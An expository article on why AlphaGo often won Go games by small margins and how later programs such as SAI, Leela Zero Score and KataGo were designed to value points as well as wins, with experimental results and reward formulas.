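The final margin is a poor measure of how close a game was. Ke lost the first game by half a point and resigned the second, two days later, after move 155, but the second was probably closer. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had rated the first 50 moves of the second game as even and the next 50 as very close, Uberdude reported. According to DeepMind's report on the game, David Silver said that AlphaGo's estimates had, if anything, favored Ke after the opening and had pointed to a win for AlphaGo only towards the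 end. DeepZenGo put Ke's chance of winning as high as 60% and began to favor AlphaGo only after about 100 moves.

Near the end of game two, AlphaGo also made its position safer without an obvious sacrifice. Redmond expected it to protect its unsettled stones on the left directly. Instead it started an exchange in the upper left corner and gave up a stone there to settle the left side. In Uberdude's diagram of a possible continuation, Black also captures a white stone and makes a good profit. A leading program can therefore reduce its risk without losing points, in which case the reduction can't be seen in the score.

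### Which games ended in a count

On the day of the first game, 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo beats world best Ke Jie* told its readers that AlphaGo "tends to win by small margins." The results in *AlphaGo*, the online catalogue of its games, make it possible to check this:

| Games | Played | Counted | Winning margins in the counted games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, 2015 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
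| Self-play with commentary, 2016 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Lee Sedol, 2016 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Online games, 2016–2017 | 60 | 14 | 0.5 (twice), 1.5 (three times), 2.5 (three times), 4.5 (twice), 5.5 (three times), 7.5 |
| Ke Jie, 2017 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pair and team games, 2017 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Self-play, released May 2017 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Self-play videos, July 2017 | 5 | 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Total | 133 | 19 | |

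Only 19 of these 133 games ended in a count, while 113 ended in resignation and one on time. The catalogue also includes 83 games by AlphaGo Zero, but gives no margins for them.

Thirteen of the nineteen margins were 2.5 points or less, and the median was 2.5. So 9to5Google was right about the counted games, though most of the large wins had ended in resignation and were not counted. AlphaGo won six of the counted games by between 4.5 and 7.5 points, so it did not always let its lead shrink to the minimum. One of the six was a fast online game against Ke in December 2016, which AlphaGo won by 5.5 points. AlphaGo had the same objective in that game and the half-point game, and the smaller margin is not evidence that Ke had almost caught up by May.

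A program that ignores the margin of victory would produce this kind of scatter. When two moves are equally likely to win, it doesn't favor the one that loses points, so some of its leads will last to the end and others will shrink. A program that aimed to win by half a point would produce far more half-point wins than the four in the table.

### Moves 210 and 214

Morandin, Amato and colleagues write in *SAI* (2019) that AlphaGo is known to play suboptimal moves in the endgame, and cite as examples moves 210 and 214 on page 252 of a book. The book is evidently *Invisible*, a collection of 73 games with commentary by Antti Törmänen, a Finnish professional. In an earlier paper, also called *SAI* (2018), they cite *Invisible* by name when they say that programs like AlphaGo choose suboptimal moves when ahead and often win by a small margin.

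It is less certain which game the moves come from. In Törmänen (2017), *Invisible*, the part on the Future of Go Summit starts on page 239 and the appendix on page 270, so page 252 belongs to one of the summit's five games. Three of them lasted long enough to have a move 214:

- the first game against Ke, with 289 moves
- the game against the team of five professionals, with 254
- a Pair Go game, with 220, in which each side consisted of a human player and a copy of AlphaGo taking turns

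White plays the even-numbered moves, and AlphaGo was White, or half of the White team, in all three games. Morandin and colleagues later refer to games in the book "not ending by resignation," which suggests the Ke game, the only one of the three that went to a count. The page number is less helpful. If the five games took up equal space in the order of play, page 252 would fall in the Pair Go game, but the book's introduction to the summit and a longer commentary on the first game could easily put it in the Ke game.

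If the moves do come from the Ke game, the game record shows what they did. With move 210, a stone on the left edge, AlphaGo threatened to capture seven black stones, and Ke saved them with his next move. Move 214 filled a point in AlphaGo's own area and connected three white stones to the rest. Ke could have captured those three stones if he had played there first.

Both moves had a purpose, so if they lost points, it was because a better move was available, such as a more efficient way of playing on the left or a larger move elsewhere. Whether there was one is unclear from the record. An example needs more than a move number, because a reader who knew only that move 214 was suboptimal might think it achieved nothing, when it in fact removed a real threat.

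The wider claim that AlphaGo often won by small margins is based on few games. The book's 73 commented games include all sixty online games, the Lee and summit games, and three self-play games. Even with the Fan games in the appendix, only 17 games in the book ended in a count, and 11 of those were decided by 2.5 points or less.

*Invisible* would also be a weak source for how many points a move lost. In a review, RobertJasiek found its judgments of who was ahead mostly inaccurate, partial or speculative. Most games get two to four pages, and he complained that the sparse diagrams made the endgames especially hard to follow.

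### Lost points in the self-play games

DeepMind released fifty games that AlphaGo had played against itself, ten on the last day of the summit and forty the day after. Törmänen's book does not include them. Redmond reviewed them one by one in a video series with Chris Garlock of the American Go Association, and by May 2020 the series had reached game 39, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020).

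Redmond reportedly often found the winning side losing points carelessly near the end. With about twenty moves left, it might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points, then play some inferior moves and win by 0.5. These moves did not make the win any safer, but the winning side never gave away enough to lose. Redmond thought this happened because AlphaGo aimed only to win and its win was already certain. The report is second-hand and doesn't identify the games, so readers can't use it to check particular moves.

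If the description is accurate, these are indifferent moves. Hassabis's remark about taking less risk doesn't explain them, because there was no risk left to reduce. The best evidence for indifference is that AlphaGo stopped losing points before it lost the lead. A player who was simply careless with a lead of 1.5 points would sometimes lose two points and the game, but a program that maximizes its probability of winning gives up only points that don't affect the result. When giving up more points would turn a win into a defeat, the moves differ as much as possible in their probability of winning, and the search easily detects the difference.

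Some of the reported losses of points may come from how the score was counted. When Black makes the last move, a commentator who counts territory, as Japanese professionals usually do, may find White 1.5 points ahead, and White may then win by 0.5 under area scoring without having lost any points. This difference in counting can't explain a fall from 2.5 to 0.5, so such falls are better evidence that AlphaGo gave up points.

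All fifty games ended in resignation, so none has an official final score. That alone doesn't rule out Redmond's margins, because fourteen of the games lasted more than 300 moves, longer than the Ke game, and by then an expert can usually count the result. A more serious difficulty is that both players were copies of the same program. If the winning copy was certain of its win with twenty moves left, the losing copy should have been about as certain of its defeat and should have resigned.

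Under AlphaGo's 2015 rule, the losing copy would have resigned once its best move had less than a 10% chance of winning. If the copies agreed on the odds, the winning copy's chance was at most 90% while the game continued, and at 90% a lost point can still matter. Either the moves that lost points had some benefit, or the search failed to detect how much they reduced the chance of winning.

This objection depends on how the losing copy decided when to resign, and DeepMind may have set a lower resignation threshold for these games or applied none until late in the game. The two copies may also have judged the position differently, with the losing copy overrating its threats, as AlphaGo seems to have done in game four against Lee, and the winning copy correctly treating the game as won. Play would then have continued long after the result was settled. Indifference remains the most likely explanation,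 although AlphaGo may have rated the win as less certain than Redmond did.

It also matters how reliably an expert can say that a move removed no risk. The 2016 self-play game that Fan analyzed is a useful test of this because he had AlphaGo's estimates. White won by resignation after 202 moves.

| Stage of the game | White's win rate | What Fan says about the play |
|---|---|---|
| Around move 83 | 51.5% | Gu and Zhou thought White was far ahead |
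| Move 106 | 44% | A trade in the center had favored Black |
| Move 133 | 47% | White had lost territory with move 126, which Fan calls a mistake |
| After move 142 | 65% | White had connected its stones across the center |
| Move 168 | 80% | Black had made an outright loss at move 153, probably out of desperation |

White's move 126 gave up territory, and Fan could find nothing it gained in return. He considered whether AlphaGo preferred the clearest line of play, but still judged the move a mistake. The program estimated that White was slightly behind, so the move did not reduce risk to protect a lead, and the game was too even for the lost points not to matter.

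Move 136 also seemed to give away points. Fan, Gu and Zhou studied it for several hours and at first concluded that it prepared a later connection between White's stones. Zhou then found a reply that broke the connection, but the three saw that White would still do well. White's win rate began to rise around this move.

Redmond's cases were easier to judge because a professional can count nearly every remaining move when twenty moves are left and the large groups are settled. Redmond is therefore much less likely to have overlooked a hidden purpose than someone commenting on move 136. He could still be wrong about a particular move, since he would be judging it without AlphaGo's evaluation of the alternatives.

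At the end of the summit, DeepMind announced a teaching tool that would show the public AlphaGo's analysis of Go positions (Google, *AlphaGo's next move*). The tool came out in December 2017 with win rates for about 6,000 openings. It didn't cover endgames, where most of the disputed moves occurred.

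## Training programs to care about points: SAI and Leela Zero Score, 2018–2022

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody outside the company could change its goal and see whether it stopped giving up points. Researchers instead worked with Leela Zero, an open-source program that Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers built to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned only from wins and losses. In 2018 a mostly Italian group that included Pascutto turned Leela Zero into SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, which can aim for a larger win.

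The obvious way to make a program play for points is to train it on the margin instead of the winner. In theory, this should not make the program win less often, because Go involves no chance and the move with the largest guaranteed margin also wins whenever a win is possible. Yet Go programmers generally believed that training on the score "does not work," according to *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022), which tested the belief.

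### The objection to averaging scores

In the first SAI paper, Morandin and colleagues gave a reason for the belief. A program like AlphaGo Zero values a move by averaging its estimates for many later positions. If those estimates are scores, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain half-point win.

For instance, suppose a move wins by 60.5 points in 20 of 100 evaluations and loses by 9.5 in the other 80. Its average score is +4.5, so a program that averages scores prefers it to a move that always wins by 0.5.

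The problem comes from averaging over uncertain estimates. A program that could calculate every line to the end would find the opponent's refutation and reject the riskier move, whether it played for points or for the win.

In their 2019 paper, Morandin and colleagues added that a single point can change the winner, which they expected to make training on scores unstable. This could happen, for example, if the network were trained to minimize squared error. A network that predicts a win by 0.5 when the game ends in a loss by 1.5 has a squared error of 4, while one that misjudges a large group by 40 points has an error of 1,600. Training would mostly correct the second mistake, even though the first also gets the winner wrong.

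### Win probabilities for 41 values of komi

A value network can learn about points while still predicting the probability of winning. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, trained a network with 41 outputs, each the probability that Black would win at a different komi, from −12.5 to 27.5. They had their program play 30 million games against itself to the end, then counted the score of each game. If Black finished 3 points ahead on the board, the game counted as a Black win at every komi below 3 and as a loss at every komi above it.

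For one position from a human game, the network gave Black these chances:

| Komi | Black's win probability |
|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 68% |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 60% |
| 3.5 and 4.5 | 51% |
| 5.5 and 6.5 | 42% |
| 7.5 and 8.5 | 34% |

The values come in pairs because the difference in area is nearly always odd, and only 1.5% of the self-play games ended with an even difference. The network's estimate of the score is the point where Black's chance crosses 50%, which here is a Black lead of 5 points before komi. The game ended with Black 3 points ahead.

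This was useful even for a program designed only to win. An expanded version of the network also predicted who would own each point of the board at the end. In 500 fast games at a komi of 7.5, a program using this version won 67.6% against the same program with an ordinary value network. With only the komi outputs, the program won 60.4%, and with only the ownership predictions it did about as well. Scores and ownership probably helped because the network then learned more from each training game than who had won.

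The network also removed Kierulf's objection to dynamic komi, which was that a value network trained at one komi cannot evaluate positions at another. When the program gave its opponent three handicap stones, it won 41.6% of its games with dynamic komi and 30.4% without it. When it gave four stones, it won 18.4% with dynamic komi and 10.8% without it. In even games, the difference was within the margin of error.

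Morandin and colleagues objected to using one finished game to train the network on every komi, because this is reliable only if both players fight for every point to the end. Suppose White leads by 10.5 points, plays several indifferent moves and wins by 0.5. The game would then be labeled a loss for White with two points less komi, although White could have won easily at that komi by keeping the points. The indifferent moves distort what the network learns about every komi except the one used in the game.

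### SAI's two numbers

SAI replaces the 41 outputs with two, α and β. If the player to move receives x bonus points, the estimated win probability is

σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

The bonus x is the komi when White is to move and minus the komi when Black is. The number α is the player's expected lead on the board before komi, so at x = −α the bonus cancels the lead and the win probability is one half. β sets how steeply the win probability rises with x. A high β means the score is nearly settled, so a point or two around the expected lead decides the game.

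With α = 4.3 and β = 0.175 for Black, the curve comes within about half a percentage point of all five values in the table above, if each pair of komi is treated as one komi halfway between the two. The table covers only one position, but the fit suggests that two numbers can describe most of what Wu's network had learned about it.

Learning two numbers from wins and losses is harder than learning one. A player has an 88% chance of winning when leading by 2 points after komi with β = 1, and also when leading by 1 point with β = 2. A program can't distinguish these cases from games played at a single komi. But if the komi moves 2 points against the player, the chance falls to 50% in the first case and 12% in the second.

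Morandin and colleagues therefore had SAI replay some positions at a different komi:

1. SAI plays a game against itself at a komi close to the fair one.
2. Each position in that game has a small chance, 2% in the 9×9 experiments, of becoming the start of a new game.
3. The program sets the new komi so that, by its own estimate of α, the position is even.
4. SAI plays the new game to the end, and the network learns from its winner as usual.

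On the 9×9 board, a third of the training games were branches of this kind. In ordinary self-play, a player who is 15 points ahead can waste ten without changing the result, so the network doesn't learn that those points matter. In the branch, the same position is even, and wasting ten points almost certainly loses, so wins and losses alone can teach the program that those points matter.

### Choosing where to look

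Two settings, λ and μ, control how much SAI plays for points during a game. Both lie between 0 and 1, and μ is never larger than λ. At each turn the program calculates its win probability p at the real komi, then works out how many points it would have to give away for that probability to fall to

(1 − λ)p + λ/2

It sets a second handicap the same way, with μ in place of λ. The search then values each later position by its average win probability over all the handicaps between these two. With λ = μ = 0, the program maximizes its ordinary win probability. With λ = μ = 1, it plays as if the komi made the current position even. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, it averages over every komi from the real one to the one that would make the current position even.

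The program sets the range of handicaps at the current position and keeps it for the whole search. If it chose a new range for each later position, a line in which it blundered would receive a smaller handicap, which would make the blunder look less harmful than it was.

One position from the 2018 paper, on a 7×7 board, shows the effect. White is to move, leads by 5 points on the board and receives a komi of 9.5, so White is winning by 14.5. Thirteen SAI networks estimated α at 4.8 and β at 1.622 on average, which puts White's lead at 14.3 points. Suppose one move keeps that lead and another costs two points, with β unchanged. The formula gives these values:

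| Setting | Move that keeps the points | Move that loses two points |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 63.1% | 6.6% |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 50.0% | 3.8% |

In the first row, the two moves differ by about two billionths, far less than any search can detect. In the second, they differ by eleven percentage points, so SAI plays the move that keeps the points.

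Setting λ = 1 and μ = 0 also avoids much of the problem with averaging scores. Averaging the win probability over every handicap from 0 to the current lead, M, gives the same ranking as averaging the margin with every loss counted as 0 and every win by more than M counted as M. A win by 60.5 points is then worth no more than the current lead, so a few huge wins cannot outweigh many small ones.

Like dynamic komi, the setting can still make a program choose a risky move over a safe win. With a lead of 14.3 points, SAI would choose a move that wins by 14.5 points nine times in ten and otherwise loses (a value of 0.90) over one that always wins by 8.5 points (a value of about 0.59).

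In three of the five positions that Morandin and colleagues tested, including this one, SAI chose the best move more often as λ increased. The other two showed no change, because the networks already found the best move more than 90% of the time at λ = 0. In one of those two, White would have won with any move, even a pass, but only one move kept the largest possible margin. Saturation therefore doesn't always make a program give away points, since its policy network may favor the best move anyway. But most of the training runs listed in the paper used λ = 0.5 in self-play, so some of these policy networks may have learned from SAI's own games to keep points.

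### Larger wins and fewer of them

For the 9×9 experiments, Morandin and colleagues picked three strong networks and three weaker ones from the about 1,000 that two training runs had produced. They judged the weakest, W3, to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. The table gives averages for the three strong networks, which played 400 games in each setting at a komi of 7.5.

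| Opponent and SAI's color | λ, μ | Games won | Average margin when winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3, SAI plays White | 0, 0 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| | 1, 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| | 1, 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 |
| A copy of itself, SAI plays White | 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| | 1, 0 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| | 1, 1 | 43.8% | 15.5 |
| A copy of itself, SAI plays Black | 0, 0 | 30.0% | 11.1 |
| | 1, 0 | 11.5% | 10.7 |
| | 1, 1 | 0.5% | too few wins |

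White's winning margin against W3 more than doubled when λ was set to 1, and its wins fell by less than 1%. Against an equal opponent, the same setting gained fewer points and reduced wins by about one eighth.

The margins include only the games SAI won, which can exaggerate the gain. If a riskier style turns narrow wins into losses, the average margin of the remaining wins rises even though SAI won no game by more points. Against W3, the drop in win rate from 97.2% to 80.8% could raise the average this way from 7.5 to at most 9.0, even if every additional loss would otherwise have been the narrowest possible win. The increase to 31.2 is therefore real. Against an equal opponent, the same effect could raise the average from 8.9 to as much as 14.1, which could account for most of the rise to 15.5.

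Black's results are so poor because Black starts slightly behind at a komi of 7.5, since SAI estimated the fair komi on this board at 7 points. With λ = μ = 1, a player who is behind receives imaginary bonus points until the position is evaluated as even. A loss by a point or two then counts as good enough, so the program doesn't favor the risky moves that might win.

Morandin and colleagues corrected this by having SAI play for points only when its estimated win probability was above a threshold. With λ = 1, μ = 0 and a threshold of 50%, SAI as Black won 96.2% of its games against W3, by an average of 34.7 points. When it played only to win, it won 97.2%, by an average of 17.4 points. As Black against a copy of itself, it won 29.3% of its games with the threshold, almost the same as when it played only to win.

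Imaginary bonus points sometimes helped when SAI was far behind a weaker player. In games against W3 with two handicap stones and a komi of 6.5, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of their games at λ = 0, but 12.0% and 22.5% at λ = 0.5. The third didn't improve, and raising λ to 1 didn't help any of them further.

Many games ended in resignation, so the margins depend partly on SAI's own estimates of the final score. An expert player checked the method on 20 games, which gives some protection against consistent errors, but human assessors are a better test.

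### The blind comparison with Leela Zero

In July 2019, Morandin and colleagues asked two strong amateurs, ranked 4-dan and 3-dan, to look for suboptimal moves by the winner in 40 games. A strong Leela Zero network had won half of the games against W3, and the strongest SAI network, playing with λ = 1 and μ = 0, had won the other half against the same opponent. The winner played White in every game. The amateurs worked separately and received the games in random order, without the programs' names.

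| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against W3, out of 200 | 200 | 194 |
| Games assessed, chosen at random from the wins | 20 | 20 |
| Average winning margin, as judged by the assessors | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Games without suboptimal moves | 11 | 18 |

The paper reports p = 0.013 for the last row, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 77 experiments. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.03. The evidence is fairly good, but it would be considerably weaker if two or three games had been judged differently.

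This comparison alone can't show that λ made the difference, because Leela Zero and SAI also had different networks and training. A third group of games, played by SAI with λ = 0, would have settled this. The larger experiment provides some of the missing evidence. When only λ changed, SAI's average margin against W3 rose from 7.5 to 16.6, an increase close to the difference between the two programs in the blind test.

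The assessors judged that Leela Zero played no suboptimal moves in more than half of its games, even against an opponent weak enough to give it an early lead. They had no access to the programs' win probabilities, so some of the moves they marked as suboptimal may have reduced a risk they couldn't see.

The experiment's setting makes its results hard to apply to AlphaGo. A 9×9 board has only 81 points and its games are short, so two amateurs can count most positions. W3 was also much weaker than either program. Against an equal opponent, large leads would be rarer and playing for points would turn more wins into losses. The assessors saw only won games, so their sample excluded the six that SAI lost, which may have resulted from its pursuit of larger margins.

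When Morandin and colleagues arranged matches against people, they set λ and μ to 0 because they mainly wanted to win. SAI beat the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo in all three games. It then played Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, in a series where each SAI win made the next game two points harder for it:

| Game | SAI's color | Komi | Points against SAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
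| 1 | White | 7.5 | 0 | SAI won by 2.5 |
| 2 | White | 5.5 | 2 | SAI won by resignation |
| 3 | White | 3.5 | 4 | SAI won by resignation |
| 4 | White | 1.5 | 6 | Oh won by resignation |
| 5 | Black | 13.5 | 6 | SAI won by 1.5 |

SAI could have won the first game by more than 2.5 points. Its evaluations suggested that it had been playing suboptimal moves from move 20. Based on that result, Oh might have expected to win with three more points, but SAI went on to win with handicaps of 2 and 4 points.

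### Leela Zero trained on score alone

SAI learned from wins and used its knowledge of points only when choosing moves. For the 2022 paper, the same research group trained a 9×9 version of Leela Zero, called Leela Zero Score, to predict the score difference and choose moves by it. The first SAI paper had argued against this simpler remedy.

Leela Zero Score learned to play proper Go, but not very well. It lost 14 games against a strong amateur and won one. In balanced positions it tried to gain more than the position allowed. Pasqualini and colleagues also report that it was unable to sacrifice points to improve its chance of winning. These are the mistakes one would expect from the objection to averaging scores.

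Leela Zero Score also stopped improving early. The researchers enlarged its network after about 900,000 self-play games, but it made no relevant progress over the next 400,000. They compared it with SAI through 207 matches of 20 games each and calculated Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Leela Zero Score ended about 1,500 points below SAI, so it would be expected to win roughly one game in 5,600 against it.

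That last figure is extrapolated from matches between networks of fairly similar strength, whose results the rating formula chains together. The earlier SAI papers warned that such ratings can mislead, because networks sometimes beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The exact odds are doubtful, but such an error is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the result against the amateur also suggests that the gap is real.

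### A bad target or a failed run

Pasqualini and colleagues take the result as direct evidence against training on the score difference. In the revised version of their paper, they add a theoretical argument based on games that involve chance. They show that, as in the normal-distribution model, a losing player who wants to win should make the final score more variable. A policy that maximizes the expected score ignores variability. They argue that the same applies to Go when a program's estimates are imperfect, and they checked this idea in AlphaZero-type programs with the help of a human expert.

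The argument explains why Leela Zero Score should be somewhat weaker than a program that plays to win, but not why the gap is 1,500 Elo points. The 9×9 experiments with SAI give a rough idea of how much a preference for points weakens a program during play, because the networks stayed the same and only the goal of the search changed. With λ = μ = 1, SAI's share of wins against an equal opponent fell from about 50% to 22%, averaged over both colors, a loss of a little over 200 Elo points. SAI's goal was not identical to Leela Zero Score's, since λ = μ = 1 still counts wins, only at a shifted komi. Even so, most of the gap probably arose in training.

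The evidence on training for points is thin because the researchers trained only one such program, Leela Zero Score. Their experience with SAI shows how little one run can prove. The first eight runs of SAI on the 7×7 board failed to match Leela Zero, and the ninth succeeded after Morandin and colleagues simplified the rule for branching games. Had they stopped at eight, they might have concluded that a network couldn't learn α and β. Leela Zero Score's training procedure had also been developed for wins and losses, and it still used wins to decide which new networks to keep, even though the networks were learning to maximize points.

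However, Leela Zero Score fell behind SAI within its first 200,000 games, and afterwards their ratings rose roughly in parallel. This may be because scores are hardest to learn from at the start, when both sides play almost at random and large groups live or die by accident. A few more training runs, with settings tuned for scores, would show whether the early lag is avoidable.

Score can be a good target in other games. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two tree-search programs in Carcassonne, a board game in which players draw tiles at random and collect points for the roads and cities they complete. With 400 simulations per search, the program rewarded by the difference in score beat the one rewarded by wins in 48 of 50 games when it moved second and in 45 of 50 when it moved first. With so few simulations, win-or-loss results may carry too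 little information to separate good moves from bad ones. Score differences are also much larger than 1, which makes the exploration term in the usual selection formula relatively smaller, so the programs may also have differed in how much they explored. Neither program learned anything between games, so the result applies to search rather than to training a network.

In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) tried a target between the two. Their program receives a reward equal to the share of recent training games that ended worse for its side. Winning by 60 points instead of 40 might raise the reward only from 0.97 to 0.99, so huge wins can't dominate the average. But a narrow win can rank just above a narrow loss, and in one version they added a bonus for winning.

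They tested the method on a small game with two chess kings, in which each player tries to reach the far side of the board as quickly as possible. An AlphaZero-style program rewarded only for winning got no extra reward for winning sooner. For part of its training, it kept choosing moves that still won in theory but delayed the end, until the game reached the move limit and was drawn. The program with the rank-based reward learned to win quickly. Treating all winning moves as equal had made the first program draw games it could have won, which Redmond reportedly never saw happen in AlphaGo's self-play games. Schmidt and colleagues thought their method would suit Go but had not yet tried it there.

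Experiments with Go programs suggest that points are more useful as a supplement to winning than as a replacement for it. Wu's network became stronger when it learned about points, and SAI could win by more when it used them to a limited extent, but Leela Zero Score became weak when points replaced winning altogether. KataGo, a program first described in 2019, has winning as its main goal and points as a smaller one.

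## How KataGo and Leela Chess Zero handle won positions, 2019 to today

KataGo's author, David Wu, who writes in Go forums as lightvector, defended counting wins in the 2017 discussion of AlphaGo's endgame. But *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a second reward, for points, which he added to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with a handicap. KataGo adds the value of the points to the value of the win, whereas SAI plays for points by shifting the komi inside its search.

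### What a point is worth to KataGo

As in AlphaGo, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If the final margin is x points, KataGo adds

c · f((x − x₀)/b), where f(y) = (2/π) arctan(y)

Here b is the width of the board, normally 19, and c sets how much points matter compared with winning. Wu began KataGo's main training run with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The function f is steep near zero and levels off towards −1 and +1.

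Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the average final margin that its neural network predicts for the current position. A move therefore gets a positive score reward if it leads to a better margin than x₀, and a negative one if the margin is worse.

A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so one percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02. At c = 0.4, ten extra points are worth 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(10/19) = 0.123, the same as 6.2 percentage points of win probability. The table gives the same conversion for other margins on a full board.

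| Points above x₀ | Worth at c = 0.5 | Worth at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 16.0 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

These values apply when the final margin is certain. In practice the network predicts an average margin and a standard deviation, and KataGo averages f over that normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 20 points, raising the average margin by ten points adds only 4.2 percentage points at c = 0.4. Points therefore count for less early in a game, when the score is still very uncertain.

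Resetting x₀ matters most when the lead is large. If x₀ were always zero, a program leading by 60 points would be on the flat part of the curve, where ten more points are worth about half a percentage point. With x₀ at 60, those ten points are worth 6.2 percentage points again, so KataGo still has a reason to play well in a handicap game it is winning easily.

### Which point-losing moves the reward prevents

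The score reward should prevent most indifferent moves. In the earlier endgame example, KataGo's reward is 0.078 higher for the move that left White 8.5 points ahead than for the one that left White 2.5 points ahead, which is equivalent to almost 4 percentage points of win probability. KataGo's exploration constant is 1.1, compared with AlphaGo's 5. With KataGo's constant in the formula used for AlphaGo, the move that keeps the points overtakes a move with three times its prior probability after about 200 visits. If the difference is only two points, this takes about 1,700 visits, so a short search can still give up a point or two.

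The score reward also prevents some moves that give up points for good reason. In the earlier example of a complicated position, simplifying lost White six points on average but raised the win probability from 95.2% to 97.7%. For KataGo at c = 0.4, those six points are worth almost 4 percentage points of win probability, more than the 2.5 gained by simplifying, so it should keep the position complicated where AlphaGo should simplify. At the paper's settings, the score reward is too large to be just a tie-breaker, although Go players often describe it as one.

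KataGo won't take very large risks for points because the curve flattens. Suppose it leads by 20 points and can either keep that lead for certain or try for 30, with some risk of losing by 20. A program that maximized its average score would accept a risk of up to 20%. KataGo at c = 0.4 would accept about 5%, and a program that maximized only its chance of winning would accept none.

Flattening also answers the objection that Morandin and colleagues raised against averaging scores. With x₀ at 0.5, KataGo's score reward alone favors a certain win by 0.5 over a move that wins by 60.5 one time in five and otherwise loses by 9.5. This is because the 60-point gain counts only 2.6 times as much as the ten-point loss. Wu notes that the curve also keeps the program from avoiding unlikely but large losses too strongly, which leaves it some freedom to gamble when it is behind.

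### The effect on strength

Wu's paper shows that KataGo learned more efficiently when its network also predicted the final score and the owner of each point on the board. But a program can predict points without playing for them, and the paper doesn't compare KataGo with and without its reward for a higher score. During training, a new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it. Those games can't show whether the reward made KataGo win less often, since both networks played with it.

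Playing for points did not keep KataGo from becoming very strong. Its final network was rated 76 Elo points above ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, a gap that corresponds to winning about 61% of games between the two. KataGo reached that level with about a fiftieth of the computation. But Wu had made many other improvements, which could easily have hidden a modest loss of strength from playing for points.

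The reward may also have helped in training. KataGo played its training games without resigning because its training required final scores. If the losing side's win probability stayed below 5% for five turns, the program searched less and recorded fewer positions, down to about one in ten. Wu argues that these positions still had some value, since moves that gain points are better than those that lose them even after the winner is clear. He also varied the komi, usually by about a point around 7 but by much more in 5% of games, so the network trained on many positions where an ordinary lead was not enough to win.

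KataGo's reward has changed since the paper. A question in the 2022 forum thread *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* lists separate settings for "static" and "dynamic" score rewards, and two more for the center of the dynamic one. The names suggest that only part of the reward now depends on the predicted score. The figures for c = 0.4 describe the paper's version and may not apply to later ones.

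### Tests against perfect endgame play

Smith (2021) wrote in *KataGo*, a post to a chess program's mailing list, that KataGo didn't play slack moves and was the top-rated program on a public Go server. He gave no games or measurements. Husna and Müller (2025) measured KataGo's endgame play in *Analysing KataGo* by comparing its moves with those of a program that solves certain endgames exactly.

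They started from 22 puzzles in a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver played games from some of these positions, and Husna and Müller gave KataGo the positions that arose. They also used simplified versions of one puzzle. In most positions, one available move was at least as valuable as every other, so they could check whether KataGo found it or only found some move that kept the best possible result. With a strong network and 100 visits per move, the averages over five runs were:

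| Source of the positions | Positions | Kept the best result | Found the most valuable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played by the solver | 125 | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 345 | 100% | 73.8% |

Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and has not learned the small differences between moves. But a less valuable move doesn't always give up points. If two moves lead to the same final score under perfect play, choosing the less valuable one loses no points against a perfect opponent, and KataGo's score reward gives it no reason to prefer the other. The table therefore shows that KataGo can still be indifferent between moves, but not how many points it loses that way.

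KataGo lost some games it should have won. In matches against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the solver's positions. In one of the original puzzles, it failed to find the only winning move and rated every move below 40%, even when Husna and Müller let it search for more than 200,000 visits. The puzzles are much harder than most real endgames, but they show that a strong program can misjudge a position where only small moves remain.

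### Score lead and win probability in analysis tools

Husna and Müller note that amateurs and professionals use KataGo very widely for study. Analysis programs based on it display a score lead beside the win probability. If White's lead drops from 20 points to 10 while the win probability stays at 99%, only the score lead shows the lost points. But someone who looks only at the score lead may take a sound, safe move for a mistake, as commentators sometimes did with AlphaGo.

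KataGo at first reported the average final score it expected, and many users read this as a player's lead in points. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu gave an example of how the average can mislead. Suppose the program is behind and can choose between a quiet move that loses by about 4 points and a complicated one that usually loses by much more but occasionally wins. If it chooses the complicated move, its average result might be a loss by 20, even though 4 more points would make the game even.

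At c = 0.4, the 16 points between these results are worth about 9 percentage points of win probability. The program in Wu's paper would therefore choose the complicated move only if that move won at least about 9% of the time. AlphaGo, which ignored points, would choose it for any detectable chance of winning.

Wu decided to display the number of points that would make the game even. He kept the old average score inside the program's reward, because he worried that replacing it there would break the mathematics of adding points to wins. A strong amateur, dfan, wanted to see both values for a while, since comparing them could be informative. Another player, Yakago, thought two score estimates would be too many.

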